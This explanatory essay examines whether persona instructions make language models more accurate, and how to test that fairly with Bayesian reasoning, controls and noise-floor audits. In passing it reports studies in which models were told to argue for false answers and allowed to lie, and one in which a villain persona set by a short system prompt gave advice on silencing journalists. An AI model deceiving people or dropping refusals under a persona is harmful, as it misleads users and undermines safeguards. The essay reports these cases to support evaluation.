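# Persona Prompts and Accuracy: Telling a Different Answer from a Correct One

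## What a persona instruction can change in an answer

A persona instruction tells a language model what character to answer as, such as "You are a cardiologist", "Reply as a sceptic would" or "Speak as Charles Darwin in 1882". Some people want a tone of voice or a character for a game, but many hope that a model in the role of an expert will get more questions right. The instruction usually has a visible effect on the answer's vocabulary and confidence, and sometimes on its conclusion. Whether the new answer is more likely to be true is a separate question, and it is easy to overlook when the model has been told to answer like an expert.

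The natural point of comparison is the default answer: the answer the same model gives to the same question without the persona instruction.

### From prompt to answer

A large language model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write its core as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). The vertical bar means "given", so this is the probability of each possible next token given the tokens so far. To produce an answer, software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the step with the longer text. A paragraph takes a hundred or more draws.

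A language model predicts each token from the text before it, and a persona instruction adds tokens to that text. Putting "You are a marine biologist" before a question about fish makes the words that tend to follow such a description more likely. Shanahan and colleagues argue that if the model has generalised well from its training text, the most plausible continuation is what we would expect from someone who fits the description.

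Repeated runs differ because the model draws each token at random from a probability distribution. Suppose that after "The largest living fish is the" a model gives "whale" a probability of 0.90 and "basking" 0.06. Most runs will name the whale shark, and about six in a hundred will name the basking shark. Those six will probably go on to describe the wrong animal in detail, because "basking" is now part of the text that every later draw depends on. An operator can set the software to always take the most probable token. That removes most of the variation, but the answers then no longer show how probable the second choice was.

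Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the point with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks what the object is. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, because it never settled on one at the start.

A persona instruction does not change the knowledge stored in the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training. "You are a cardiologist" therefore adds no cardiology. An instruction can supply only the facts written into it, such as a dosage table in a persona description. Otherwise, it can only change which stored patterns appear in the answer. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes this limit by comparing the model to an author and the persona to a character in the author's story. If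 a character miscounts the letters in "strawberry", the likely reason is that the author does not know the count either, and making the character a professor of linguistics would not help.

### The default answer has a character too

On Marks and colleagues' account, a model's default answer also comes from a simulated character, which is a reason not to treat a persona answer as a performance added to the model's plain speech. In pre-training, a model learns to simulate many kinds of speaker by learning to predict a huge body of text. In post-training, developers heavily refine one of these characters, the "Assistant", by training the model on dialogues between the Assistant and a user and rewarding the replies they like.

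Some models come with a persona instruction by default. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested six open models in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, has a default system message that introduces it as Qwen and as a helpful assistant. They kept this message in the model's no-persona condition, and also tested the model with an empty system message to see what effect the default message had.

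The default character makes odd mistakes of its own. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out in its reasoning that the equation holds, but began its reply by calling it incorrect, then apologised and reversed itself. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic. So when a persona's answer differs from the default answer, the default may be the wrong one. The default answer is a baseline for measuring what a persona changes, but judging whether an answer is correct requires an answer key established independently of the model.

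### Style, compliance and correctness

A persona instruction can change an answer's style, compliance and correctness. Style is the answer's wording and presentation, including its length, tone, jargon, hedging and layout. Compliance is how closely the answer follows the instruction, including whether it stays in character. Correctness is whether its claims about the world are true. People confuse the three because they often change together, but each can change without the others.

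A persona instruction can change the style of an answer, and two answers can differ only in style while both are correct and in role. For example, when a model is told to answer as a geologist and asked for the hardest mineral on the Mohs scale, one run gives "Diamond, in my professional opinion." Another gives "In all my years of scratching specimens in the field, I have yet to meet a mineral that marks a diamond."

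Two answers can each be one short, plain, true sentence and still differ in whether they comply with the persona instruction. Suppose the instruction is "You are a chemistry teacher; give pupils a hint, never the answer", and the question asks for the symbol for sodium. "It comes from the Latin name, natrium" complies, but "It is the letters Na" does not, because it gives the answer.

Correctness can shift on a single digit. A model in the role of a history teacher writes "Napoleon lost at Waterloo in 1815, class", and on another run "Napoleon lost at Waterloo in 1816, class". A reader who does not know the date has nothing in the wording to go by. (Some roles call for a false answer, and there compliance and correctness pull against each other.)

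Two versions of the same persona can answer one question alike and another very differently. In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used several methods to give GPT-4.1 the persona of Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, and asked each version who it was. The replies were nearly identical. Then they asked how a leader could silence critical journalists. The version built from examples in the prompt dropped the persona and refused, while the version built from a two-sentence system prompt gave advice in the villain's voice. Their scores mostly measure harmful behaviour and reveal little about factual accuracy, but in both cases a model's convincing claim to be someone is a poor guide to what else has changed.

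### Two dice

In an example from Hu and colleagues, a model given a persona meant to keep its answers correct gets a simple probability problem wrong. The task is to find the probability that two dice total at least 3. There are 6 × 6 = 36 equally likely outcomes, and only one of them, a one on each die, totals less than 3. The probability is therefore 35/36, or about 97 per cent.

Mistral-7B, a small open model, counted correctly by default and answered 35/36. When a mathematics persona was added before the same question, it wrote that "3 + 6 = 9 outcomes" fall below 3. That count would give a probability of 27/36, or 75 per cent. A judge model (a language model that scores another model's answers) gave the default answer 9 out of 10 and the persona answer 1.5.

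The persona prompt came in three lengths. The shortest is just "You are a mathematician." Both longer versions tell the model to double-check its calculations and call accuracy its highest value. It is odd to ask for correctness as if it were a style. A model can supply jargon on request because that only requires favouring certain words. It can also write out a check, which will sometimes catch a slip. But the same next-token process produces both the check and the sum, and putting the word "rigorous" in a prompt does not guarantee that the model counts the dice correctly.

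One question on one small model shows only that this can happen. Another sample might have given the opposite result. Measuring how often a persona reduces accuracy takes many questions, which Hu and colleagues also ran.

In the same paper, a persona raised the score on a task that didn't depend on facts. Qwen drafted an email asking a supervisor for feedback on a quarterly report, and the default draft scored 7 out of 10. With a professional-writer persona, the draft gained a subject line, a courteous opening and three specific points for comment, and scored 9. These changes made the email better, but Hu and colleagues explain a similar gain on science questions in much the same way. They say the science persona adds no factual knowledge and steers the model towards a structured format that the judge model scores higher. Someone who saw only the higher score could easily conclude that the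 persona had improved the science.

### Two expectations

There are respectable reasons to think an expert persona should help with facts, and respectable reasons to think it should not.

A persona instruction might improve accuracy because of what models are trained on. The training text mixes textbooks with the guesses of people on forums, and a model that predicts such text well has to be able to continue both. Its answer may therefore fall short of the knowledge it has stored, because the context has called up a less informed speaker. Marks and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that has learned two characters, Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Bob cannot answer a question about the 2024 Olympics, although the model's weights contain the answer. (They use the pair to make a different point, about how a model could mislead without any character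 lying.) If the default assistant is a little like Bob on some specialist subject, then "You are a cardiologist" might call up a character more like Alice, whose answers would include knowledge that the default leaves unused.

But developers already reinforce accurate replies and penalise inaccurate ones during post-training, so the default character is designed to answer correctly where the model can. Marks and colleagues also cite interpretability work, which studies a model's internal activity, that found the Assistant to be similar to helpful, professional human types. On this view, an expert persona differs little from the default, so it changes the manner of the answer and leaves the content roughly the same. A persona might also make answers worse. Hu and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation for losses they measured, that a persona triggers instruction-following at the expense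 of recalling facts.

The effect of a persona on accuracy depends mainly on whether the model has usable knowledge that its default answer doesn't draw on. If it does, a persona should correct a fair number of wrong answers to questions the model can in principle answer, and spoil few right ones. If it doesn't, answers may still change, but the gains and losses should roughly cancel, or the losses should be larger. The result may differ between models. The argument from training text is strongest for a raw pre-trained model, the kind Shanahan and colleagues were writing about in 2023, because only the prompt steers it toward imitating a competent speaker. In the assistants most people use, post-training has already largely fixed which speaker the model imitates. The earlier experiments that Hu and colleagues list gave mixed results.

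Both expectations predict an answer that sounds more expert, so the sound of it cannot decide between them.

### Who is speaking

It is also unclear whether an answer given in character counts as a report of anything, for example, when a model playing Darwin answers that the luminiferous aether carries light.

Shanahan and colleagues argue that a language model does not have beliefs, or not in the way a person does. They distinguish the simulator, meaning the model together with the sampling process, from the characters it simulates. The characters can have beliefs in the sense that Hamlet has them, but the simulator has no beliefs and no true voice of its own, so a chatbot is "role play all the way down". Even the helpful assistant is a character. They imagine a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup, and which names France as champions because it is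 playing a person who was knowledgeable in 2018. It will keep naming France each time the reply is regenerated, whereas a model that is making things up will give different answers. Consistency across replies therefore distinguishes stored information from invention, but the stored information can still be wrong.

The account, which came with the caveat that the effect of fine-tuning on the metaphor was unclear, has since drawn objections. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that the model Claude does not role-play the assistant but "realizes" it. Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote *The Persona Selection Model*, replied by asking what the model is doing when it fills in John F. Kennedy's lines in a transcript, since it seems odd to say that it realizes Kennedy. An essay on that exchange, *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, argues that the two cases differ because a model that takes itself for an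 AI assistant, unlike one that takes itself for Kennedy, will meet users and coding tools that confirm the belief. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, go further and defend the view that characters may have beliefs of their own, which arise in the conversation between user and model. Shanahan's later paper, *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), is more open, remarking that if the words are not the model's own, it is not clear whose they are. Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, complain that researchers use "roleplay" for several incompatible ideas, and that good role play is hard to tell from sincere behaviour in any case.

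An evaluator doesn't need to settle most of this, because even if a simulated Darwin has beliefs, they are Darwin's and aren't evidence about the aether. Whether playing a character changes which statements the model itself treats as true matters more in practice. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested this with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and score a statement as true or false. The main model was Llama 3.3 70B, tested with fifteen historical personas. Under a system prompt, it said it was the assigned persona every time, but claims that the persona's era believed and we reject still scored close to other falsehoods on the same topics. Their scores shifted slightly in the persona's favour, but far too little for the probes to classify them as true.

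Training on 300 in-character exchanges per persona did little to change this. When a challenger said that many experts disagree, the trained models stood by the era's false beliefs only 14 per cent of the time, often backing down while still in character. A more thorough method, which trains a written description of the character into the weights, raised that to 62 per cent and moved the probe scores further, so the gap between what a model says and what it represents internally can narrow. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may measure how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than whether it is true.

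This evidence supports the role-play account fairly well for persona instructions, which work only through the prompt. The Darwin prompt produced Darwin's opinions, with little sign that the model had revised its own. A cardiologist prompt is harder to interpret because a cardiologist is expected to give correct answers. The role calls for statements like "I am certain, after thirty years in practice" whether or not the dose is right.

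## How much evidence a plausible answer gives

A reader without an answer key usually judges an answer by its plausibility, meaning how likely it seems to be true before anyone has checked it. Plausibility is evidence of correctness, and its strength depends on how much more often correct answers seem plausible than wrong ones do. If wrong answers seem plausible almost as often, an answer's plausibility should barely raise the reader's confidence that it is correct.

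### The odds rule

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A claim with a 70 per cent chance of being true has odds of 0.70/0.30, or 7 to 3. The probability that a claim is true equals its odds divided by the sum of the odds and one.

Let C stand for "the answer is correct", W for "the answer is wrong" and S for "the answer sounds right to this reader". Bayes' theorem gives the probability of C and of W once the reader has heard the answer:

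P(C | S) = P(S | C) × P(C) / P(S)

P(W | S) = P(S | W) × P(W) / P(S)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(S), which appears in both:

P(C | S) / P(W | S) = [P(C) / P(W)] × [P(S | C) / P(S | W)]

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds after hearing the answer. It equals the prior odds (the first bracket), which are the odds before hearing the answer, times the likelihood ratio (the second bracket). The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

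*Bayesian Updating* (2022), a set of statistics notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, applies the rule to a screening test for a disease that 0.5 per cent of people have. The test comes out positive for 99 per cent of people with the disease and 2 per cent of people without it, a likelihood ratio of about 50. A positive result therefore raises the odds of disease from 1:199 to about 1:4, so the patient is still probably healthy. Plausible answers, by contrast, usually have decent starting odds of being correct, but plausibility is a poor test of correctness.

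### Counting answers

Arbital's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* proves the same rule with fractions of a group of patients, and the method also works for answers. Suppose a model's default answers to 1,000 questions are right 70 per cent of the time, and a reader finds 95 per cent of the correct answers and 60 per cent of the wrong ones plausible. (These figures are invented.) The reader then finds 665 of the 700 correct answers plausible, and 180 of the 300 wrong ones. Of these 845 plausible answers, 665 are correct, which is 79 per cent. The odds rule gives the same result, since 7/3 × 0.95/0.60 is about 3.7, and odds of 3.7 to 1 are a probability of 79 per cent.

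If adding an expert persona leaves accuracy at 70 per cent but makes 98 per cent of correct answers and 90 per cent of wrong ones sound plausible, then 1,000 answers will include 686 plausible correct ones and 270 plausible wrong ones. A plausible answer is then correct about 72 per cent of the time. More answers sound plausible than before, but the likelihood ratio has fallen from 1.58 to 1.09, so plausibility is weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

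The persona also reduces the number of wrong answers that sound doubtful. By default, 155 of the 1,000 answers sound doubtful and 120 of those are wrong, so a reader who checked only the doubtful answers would catch 120 of the 300 errors. With the persona, only 44 answers sound doubtful, and checking them would catch 30 errors.

A real persona may also change accuracy, which would change the prior odds in the odds rule but not the likelihood ratio. In this example, the persona would have to raise accuracy from 70 to about 77 per cent for a plausible persona answer to be as trustworthy as a plausible default answer.

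### A tone made to order

An authoritative tone in a default answer can be some evidence that the answer is correct, because the tone might have been different. For example, the model may hedge more on obscure questions and also be wrong about them more often. Confident wording would then be somewhat more common among correct answers.

An instruction to sound like an expert weakens the link between a confident tone and a correct answer, because the model then uses that tone for easy and obscure questions alike. If a restaurant tells its waiters to recommend the fish every night, a diner learns nothing about tonight's fish from the recommendation. Similarly, a requested authoritative tone is good evidence that the model followed the instruction, but very weak evidence that its answer is correct.

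It is also easy to count this weak evidence several times. An answer from a cardiologist persona may contain Latin terms, a firm verdict, a numbered list and a mention of thirty years in practice. A reader might treat these as four reasons to believe it. But likelihood ratios multiply in this simple way only when the observations are independent of one another, given that the answer is correct and also given that it is wrong. Four independent signs with a ratio of 1.5 each would raise 70 per cent to 92. If one instruction produced all four, they are closer to a single sign, which would raise it to 78, and a sign that the user ordered probably has a ratio nearer 1 than 1.5. (Agreement among several personas raises the same difficulty.)

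### Errors that readers miss

An early experiment in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) came close to measuring such ratios. Five models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions, with a line added to the prompt to set their manner. One version told the model to respond assertively and persuasively, as if it knew the topic very well, which is effectively a persona instruction. Another asked for a cautious and uncertain manner, as if the topic were unfamiliar. A third asked for simple words, as if to a child, and a fourth asked for an expert's technical language.

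Without seeing these lines, crowdworkers marked which outputs contained factual errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then carefully checked 300 of the outputs themselves to estimate how many actually had errors.

| Manner requested | Crowdworkers marked a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% of outputs | 20.3% of outputs |
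| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

If we make the generous assumption that every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught more than half of the faulty outputs in the cautious group, about a fifth in the group with no added instruction, and about a tenth in the assertive group. These shares give a likelihood ratio for "a crowdworker checked this and found nothing wrong" of roughly 2.3 for cautious outputs, 1.3 for outputs with no added instruction, and 1.1 for assertive ones. The last figure is very close to the invented ratio for the expert persona.

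These ratios are rough. The researchers' 300 outputs covered five conditions, so each of their percentages rests on about sixty, and the difference between 20.3 and 24.6 could easily be chance. The figures also leave out refusals, which the cautious instruction raised from 3.5 to 24 per cent, and the cautious outputs tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. Still, the crowdworkers marked less than a third as many errors in the assertive outputs as in the cautious ones, while the researchers found about twice as many in the assertive outputs. The crowdworkers marked errors at nearly the same rate in simple and complex outputs, so the assertive manner, rather than technical language, seems to have misled them.

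Hosking and colleagues also found that a poor general impression of an answer lowers people's ratings of its specific qualities. People who were shown an answer to a different question marked it down for factual errors as well as for irrelevance, although its facts were no worse. The models in the study are long out of date, but these findings are about how readers judge answers.

### An adviser that is always wrong

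In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether people notice when an assistant they use repeatedly keeps getting things wrong. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were hard, and in the first experiments people got about half of them right.

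Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser. In most conditions the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for an assigned answer, true or false. In the first four conversations it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant adopted its answer.

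In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The adviser that had always been right won the fifth argument 95 per cent of the time, and the one that had always been wrong won it 61 per cent of the time. In the second, 128 students had the same conversations but never learned the correct answers. The figures were then 90 and 89 per cent, so being wrong four times in a row barely reduced how often the adviser won.

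In those experiments, each participant had been unsure about the fifth question. A third experiment, with 420 students, made persuasion harder by instead using the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95 per cent. Among participants who got no feedback, the always-wrong adviser still talked 48 per cent out of the right answer and the always-right adviser 38 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. With feedback, the always-wrong adviser persuaded 21 per cent and the always-right adviser 67 per cent. Some participants saw only a one-line message naming the supposed correct answer, with no argument. Overall, 17 per cent of them changed their minds, compared with 42 per cent of those who had a conversation, so much of the persuasion came from the arguments.

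Jones and colleagues also pooled 677 conversations in which the model disagreed with the participant and its track record did not reveal whether it was right. Participants came to accept true answers 81 per cent of the time and false ones 71 per cent. The likelihood ratio for "this argument persuaded me" is 0.81/0.71, or 1.14. A persuaded reader who initially gave the model's answer a 70 per cent chance of being true should raise that to 73 per cent.

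In the fourth experiment, some of the advisers were other participants, who had to argue for assigned answers in the same way. On the last question, they won 65 per cent of the arguments for true answers and 33 per cent of those for false ones, a ratio of about 2. The language model, GPT-5, won 78 per cent for true answers and 63 per cent for false ones, a ratio of about 1.2. The experiment was too small to establish that the ratios really differ. If they do, people who judge a model's argument by habits learned from talking to other people will trust it too much.

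These models were told to persuade and allowed to lie, and a model may defend an ordinary mistake less convincingly. The participants also had no financial incentive to be accurate. So 1.14 is not the ratio for a persona's answer, since a persona instruction normally asks for a manner and not for a false conclusion. But it is a measured example of how weak a convincing answer can be as evidence that the answer is correct.

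### When plausibility still counts

Plausibility is stronger evidence for a reader who can spot errors in the field. Suppose a specialist still finds 95 per cent of correct answers plausible, but only 20 per cent of wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is then 4.75, and finding an answer plausible raises the probability that it is correct from 70 per cent to 92 per cent. A pharmacist who knows the usual dose of a drug will notice a misplaced decimal point however impressive the wording. Similarly, anyone who lists the outcomes can see the mathematician persona's mistake about the two dice.

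In the conversations that Jones and colleagues collected, a judge model flagged a false statement in 94 per cent of those where a model argued for a false answer and 7 per cent of those where it argued for a true one. If a reader could recognise every false statement and found none, the likelihood ratio in favour of the answer would be about 15. For the participants, who had the same kind of conversation, the ratio was 1.14.

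Prior knowledge helped people a little in telling true arguments from false ones. According to the researchers' fitted model, true and false arguments were about equally persuasive to people who were 50 per cent sure of their first answer. Among people who were 90 per cent sure, true arguments succeeded about 77 per cent of the time and false ones about 60 per cent, a ratio of 1.3. But confidence is a poor measure of knowledge, since 45 per cent of the answers people gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong.

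In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), an interview study of ChatGPT users, most participants said they could generally recognise its errors, especially on subjects they knew. One went by whether the wording seemed weird, a clue that a persona instruction can remove. However, in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants who rated themselves as more experienced in physics, logic or probability were no harder to talk out of their answers, although they got more of the questions right at the start. People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. Only 3 per cent of the expertise ratings were "advanced", so real specialists might still do better.

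### Asking the model how sure it is

A reader who distrusts an answer's tone may ask the model to rate its confidence as a number instead. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the confidence that models state with a measure of their internal confidence, across 30 open models and ten tasks. In eight tasks, the model chose from a fixed set of answers and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The internal measure was the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer, which researchers can read directly from an open model. In the other two tasks, the model wrote its answer freely, and the internal measure was how much the meaning varied across five sampled answers.

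On single items from the fixed-answer tasks, the correlation between stated and internal confidence averaged 0.135, which means that internal confidence accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in stated confidence. Many models stated high confidence for nearly everything, which left little room for it to vary with the question. The instruction-tuned versions, the kind most people use, had a larger average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy than the raw versions (0.29 against 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1).

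Changing the tone of the prompt raised the confidence scores without making them more informative. The researchers put a line of praise, criticism or nonsense before the question and tested three small models on the eight tasks. Praise raised the average stated confidence from 8.43 to 8.81 and cut its correlation with internal confidence from 0.266 to 0.130. Criticism and nonsense, such as a remark about discussing philosophy with a toaster, also raised the average. None of these lines is a persona in the usual sense, although the praise that the model is a genius comes close. Telling the model to make its score match its internal probabilities produced no significant improvement.

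A model can also assign a high internal probability to a wrong answer. Stated confidence is sometimes useful, though. In a small test with GPT-4.1 nano, Zhang and colleagues sampled sixteen answers to each question and took a vote. Weighting each vote by the answer's stated confidence raised accuracy from 73 to 78 per cent. The scores can help to rank answers, but "nine out of ten" from a persona does not mean a 90 per cent chance of being right.

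A model's stated confidence can also stay almost the same when its answer changes. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) reports tests of vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on spatial and physical problems. Three identical assertions could make a model abandon a correct answer and report almost the same confidence in its new one. On a scale from 0 to 1, no model's average confidence moved by more than 0.079 in any condition.

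### Models and the word "expert"

Another way to check a persona's answer is to show it to a second model. Two studies from early 2026 suggest that the word "expert" may influence the second model too.

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models yes-or-no questions along with a line stating, for example, that nine experts, nine friends or nine other language models had all answered "no". The researchers chose the stated answer at random, so under every label it was right half the time and its true likelihood ratio was 1. On BoolQ, a set of reading-comprehension questions, the models gave the wrong answer 36.5 per cent of the time when nine experts had supposedly given it, and 16.0 per cent of the time when nine language models had. Without the line, they were wrong about 11 per cent of the time. The gap between experts and language models was similar on questions that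 need several steps of reasoning and on moral judgements. The label "friends" had about the same effect as "other language models".

For one model, Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers could also measure how far the line moved the probabilities of "yes" and "no". When nine experts backed the wrong answer on BoolQ, the model's odds for that answer rose on average by a factor of nearly 3,000. With nine language models, the factor was about 40. Some shift was reasonable, since nine real experts who all agree would be strong evidence and nothing in the prompt showed that these were made up. The label is a problem when it has no expertise behind it, as when the "cardiologist" is a language model with a one-line instruction.

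The supposed expert's rank also matters. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested 11 open models on exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine, adding one line in which someone endorsed an answer. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with about 8 billion parameters scored 54.3 per cent with no endorsement. A wrong endorsement lowered the score by 1.9 percentage points when it came from a first-year medical student, 3.3 from a third-year student, 9.3 from a chief resident and 35.6 from a board-certified physician. The physician's endorsement also concentrated the model's probabilities on fewer options, so the model was more certain despite being less accurate.

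Some of the other results are harder to interpret. The researchers read each model's choice directly from its probabilities for the answer letters, without letting it reason first, and several models scored close to chance before any endorsement was added. A few did better with a wrong endorsement from a junior source than with none. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems.

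Mammen and colleagues then looked for a link between expert labels and expert style. They wrote correct answers in the style of a top expert and of a beginner, without labels, and recorded the difference in the models' internal activity. When they subtracted that difference while a model was answering, a physician's wrong endorsements misled it less. This suggests that the models represent writing like an expert and being called one in partly the same way. If so, removing the label from a persona's answer before a second model reads it would remove only part of the influence, because the style would remain. The scoring would therefore also need to be designed to keep tone from biasing the judge model.

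## Setting up a fair comparison

A fair test of a persona instruction compares a model's answers with and without it on questions that have an answer key, and keeps everything else the same. Keeping everything else the same is hard because a persona instruction also makes the prompt longer, changes its wording and often includes some advice. The model would also answer a few questions differently on a second run, even with the same prompt.

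### Fix the claim first

"Expert personas help" is too vague to test. A better claim is that a particular model answers more questions correctly, from a specific set of 500 about the heart, with "You are a cardiologist" in its prompt than it does by default. Counting correct answers under both prompts would test this claim. The evaluator should write the claim down before reading any answers. A persona that leaves overall accuracy unchanged may still raise a judge model's rating, or the score in one subject out of fifty, so someone who chooses the measure afterwards will usually find an improvement.

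The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, gives the same advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It asks evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring and recommends preregistration, which means agreeing on the method and aims before collecting data. It also warns against tuning a prompt on the questions used for the final result. If an evaluator tries twenty wordings of a persona and keeps the best, some of its lead will be luck, and the evaluator can measure how much only by testing it on new questions. The default prompt should be revised just as carefully, since otherwise the persona prompt may score higher because of the extra revision rather than the persona.

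The claim should also state which questions it covers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, separates accuracy on a test's fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider range is more uncertain, because another set of 500 heart questions might have been easier or harder. It is also what most people want to know, since their own questions will not be in the test.

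### The same questions, the same settings

The model should answer every question in both conditions, each time in a fresh conversation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) explains the advantage by comparison with school exams. If one candidate scores 50 per cent on this year's exam and another scored 60 per cent on last year's, last year's questions may have been easier. If both sat the same exam, the ten-point gap is better evidence that the second candidate is stronger.

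The evaluator should keep the model version, provider, tools, reasoning effort and required answer format constant, and record them. Recording only the model's name is not enough because, as the International Network warns, different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities.

The same token limit can affect the two conditions differently. A long persona description uses up part of any limit that counts the prompt, and a persona that lengthens answers will reach the limit more often, as agents with long profession profiles did in *Scientific Agents* (Kassis, 2026). The evaluator should therefore count unfinished answers separately from wrong ones.

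### Control instructions

Suppose a 300-word description of a careful cardiologist raises accuracy by three points. The description differs from the default prompt in several ways, any of which could have caused the gain. A control instruction resembles the persona instruction but lacks the feature the evaluator wants to test. Each control below isolates a different explanation.

| Control instruction | Example | If it helps as much as the persona, the gain may come from |
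|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased neutral role | "You are a supportive aide" | Any change of wording |
| Unrelated profession | A 300-word description of a maritime lawyer | Being called an expert, whatever the field |
| Text of equal length | 300 words on storing office supplies | Having more text before the question |
| General guide to careful work | 300 words on checking units and rereading the question | Advice, which needs no identity |

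The last control matters because many expert personas also contain advice, as the longer mathematician prompts in Hu and colleagues' study did. If the advice works equally well without the mathematician persona, there is no reason to credit the persona.

The comparison also has to keep the default answer, because a control persona can lower accuracy. A model playing a maritime lawyer may answer questions about the heart as if it knew little medicine. The cardiologist persona would then score higher than the lawyer persona without being any more accurate than the default.

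Control text of equal length takes some effort to write. For *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026), a test of instruction documents for data analysis, the researchers wrote control documents about arranging a shared office-supply station. These had steps, examples and reference notes like the real documents, and were within 1 per cent of their length in tokens. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) argues for a similar control, random text, in experiments that add worked examples to a prompt. Without it, nobody can separate the effect of the examples' content from that of their length.

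Such a control can overturn a result. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) tested a small model trained only on French by putting French–English vocabulary entries before English test questions. Scores on three tasks seemed to rise by 5 to 9 points, as if the model had used the entries to translate. But with the answer format held constant, the real entries raised scores by 2.33 points and unrelated entries raised them by 2.60. Much of the original gain had come from a change in the answer format, and the rest came from having extra text in the prompt.

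### Repeating each question

Because answers vary from run to run, a different answer under a persona may have nothing to do with the persona. An evaluator has to measure the noise floor, which is how much answers vary when nothing that should matter has changed, because outputs can still vary even when the temperature is set to zero to remove deliberate randomness. The International Network mentions the way providers process requests in batches as one cause.

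In *Same Agent, Different Answers* (August 2026), Ning and Li described an audit that subtracts the noise floor. They tested a retrieval system, which searches a collection of web pages and gives a language model the eight best matches along with the question. They kept the model, prompt and settings the same while expanding the collection from one part of a web archive to all seven. For each of 400 questions, they generated two answers with the small collection and two with the large one.

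The audit has three steps. The evaluator first compares the two answers from the same condition, which shows how often identical runs disagree. Next comes a comparison of each answer from one condition with each answer from the other, which makes four pairs per question. Finally, the evaluator subtracts the disagreement between identical runs, averaged over the two conditions, from the disagreement between conditions:

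excess churn = disagreement between conditions − disagreement between identical runs

Churn is the share of questions whose answer changes between two conditions. Answers from different conditions differed in meaning 21.125 per cent of the time, but answers from identical runs also differed 10.875 per cent of the time. That leaves 10.25 points of churn for the larger collection, so comparing one answer per condition would have made its effect look about twice as large. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points.

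In an invented example, a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Canberra" 90 per cent of the time and "Sydney" 10 per cent, and with a persona the split is 60 to 40. Two default runs disagree 18 per cent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) and two persona runs 48 per cent (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), for an average of 33 per cent. A default run and a persona run disagree 42 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6). Excess churn is the difference between 42 and 33, or 9 points, much less than the 42 per cent a single comparison would suggest.

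As the example shows, excess churn is the difference between two disagreement rates, not the percentage of questions whose answer changed. Ning and Li therefore also counted the questions where the two answers matched within each condition but differed between conditions, and found 40 out of 400.

Ning and Li did not test personas, and their noise floor applies only to their model and questions. But their method needs only two conditions and repeated answers, so it can compare default and persona prompts instead of small and large collections. Several of their precautions also apply here, such as varying the order of the conditions in case the provider's service changed during the test, and keeping replies of "unknown" instead of asking again until they got a better answer.

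They also had a judge model decide whether two answers meant the same thing, without showing it which condition either came from. Comparing meanings is necessary because 74.75 per cent of the paired answers from identical runs differed in wording. The condition is harder to hide with a persona, because an answer that begins "In my thirty years of practice" reveals it. The evaluator may have to extract the bare claim from each answer before comparing them.

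Their noise floor comes from identical runs, so it shows how much answers vary by chance but not how much they vary with harmless rewording of the prompt. To measure that, an evaluator also needs to run the paraphrased neutral roles, then check whether the persona changes more answers than they do.

### Ten runs of fifty questions

Repeated runs are needed to measure noise, but they do not add questions. A popular study of tone shows how easily repeated runs get confused with additional questions. Like a persona, tone is text added to a question, and testing it raises the same problems.

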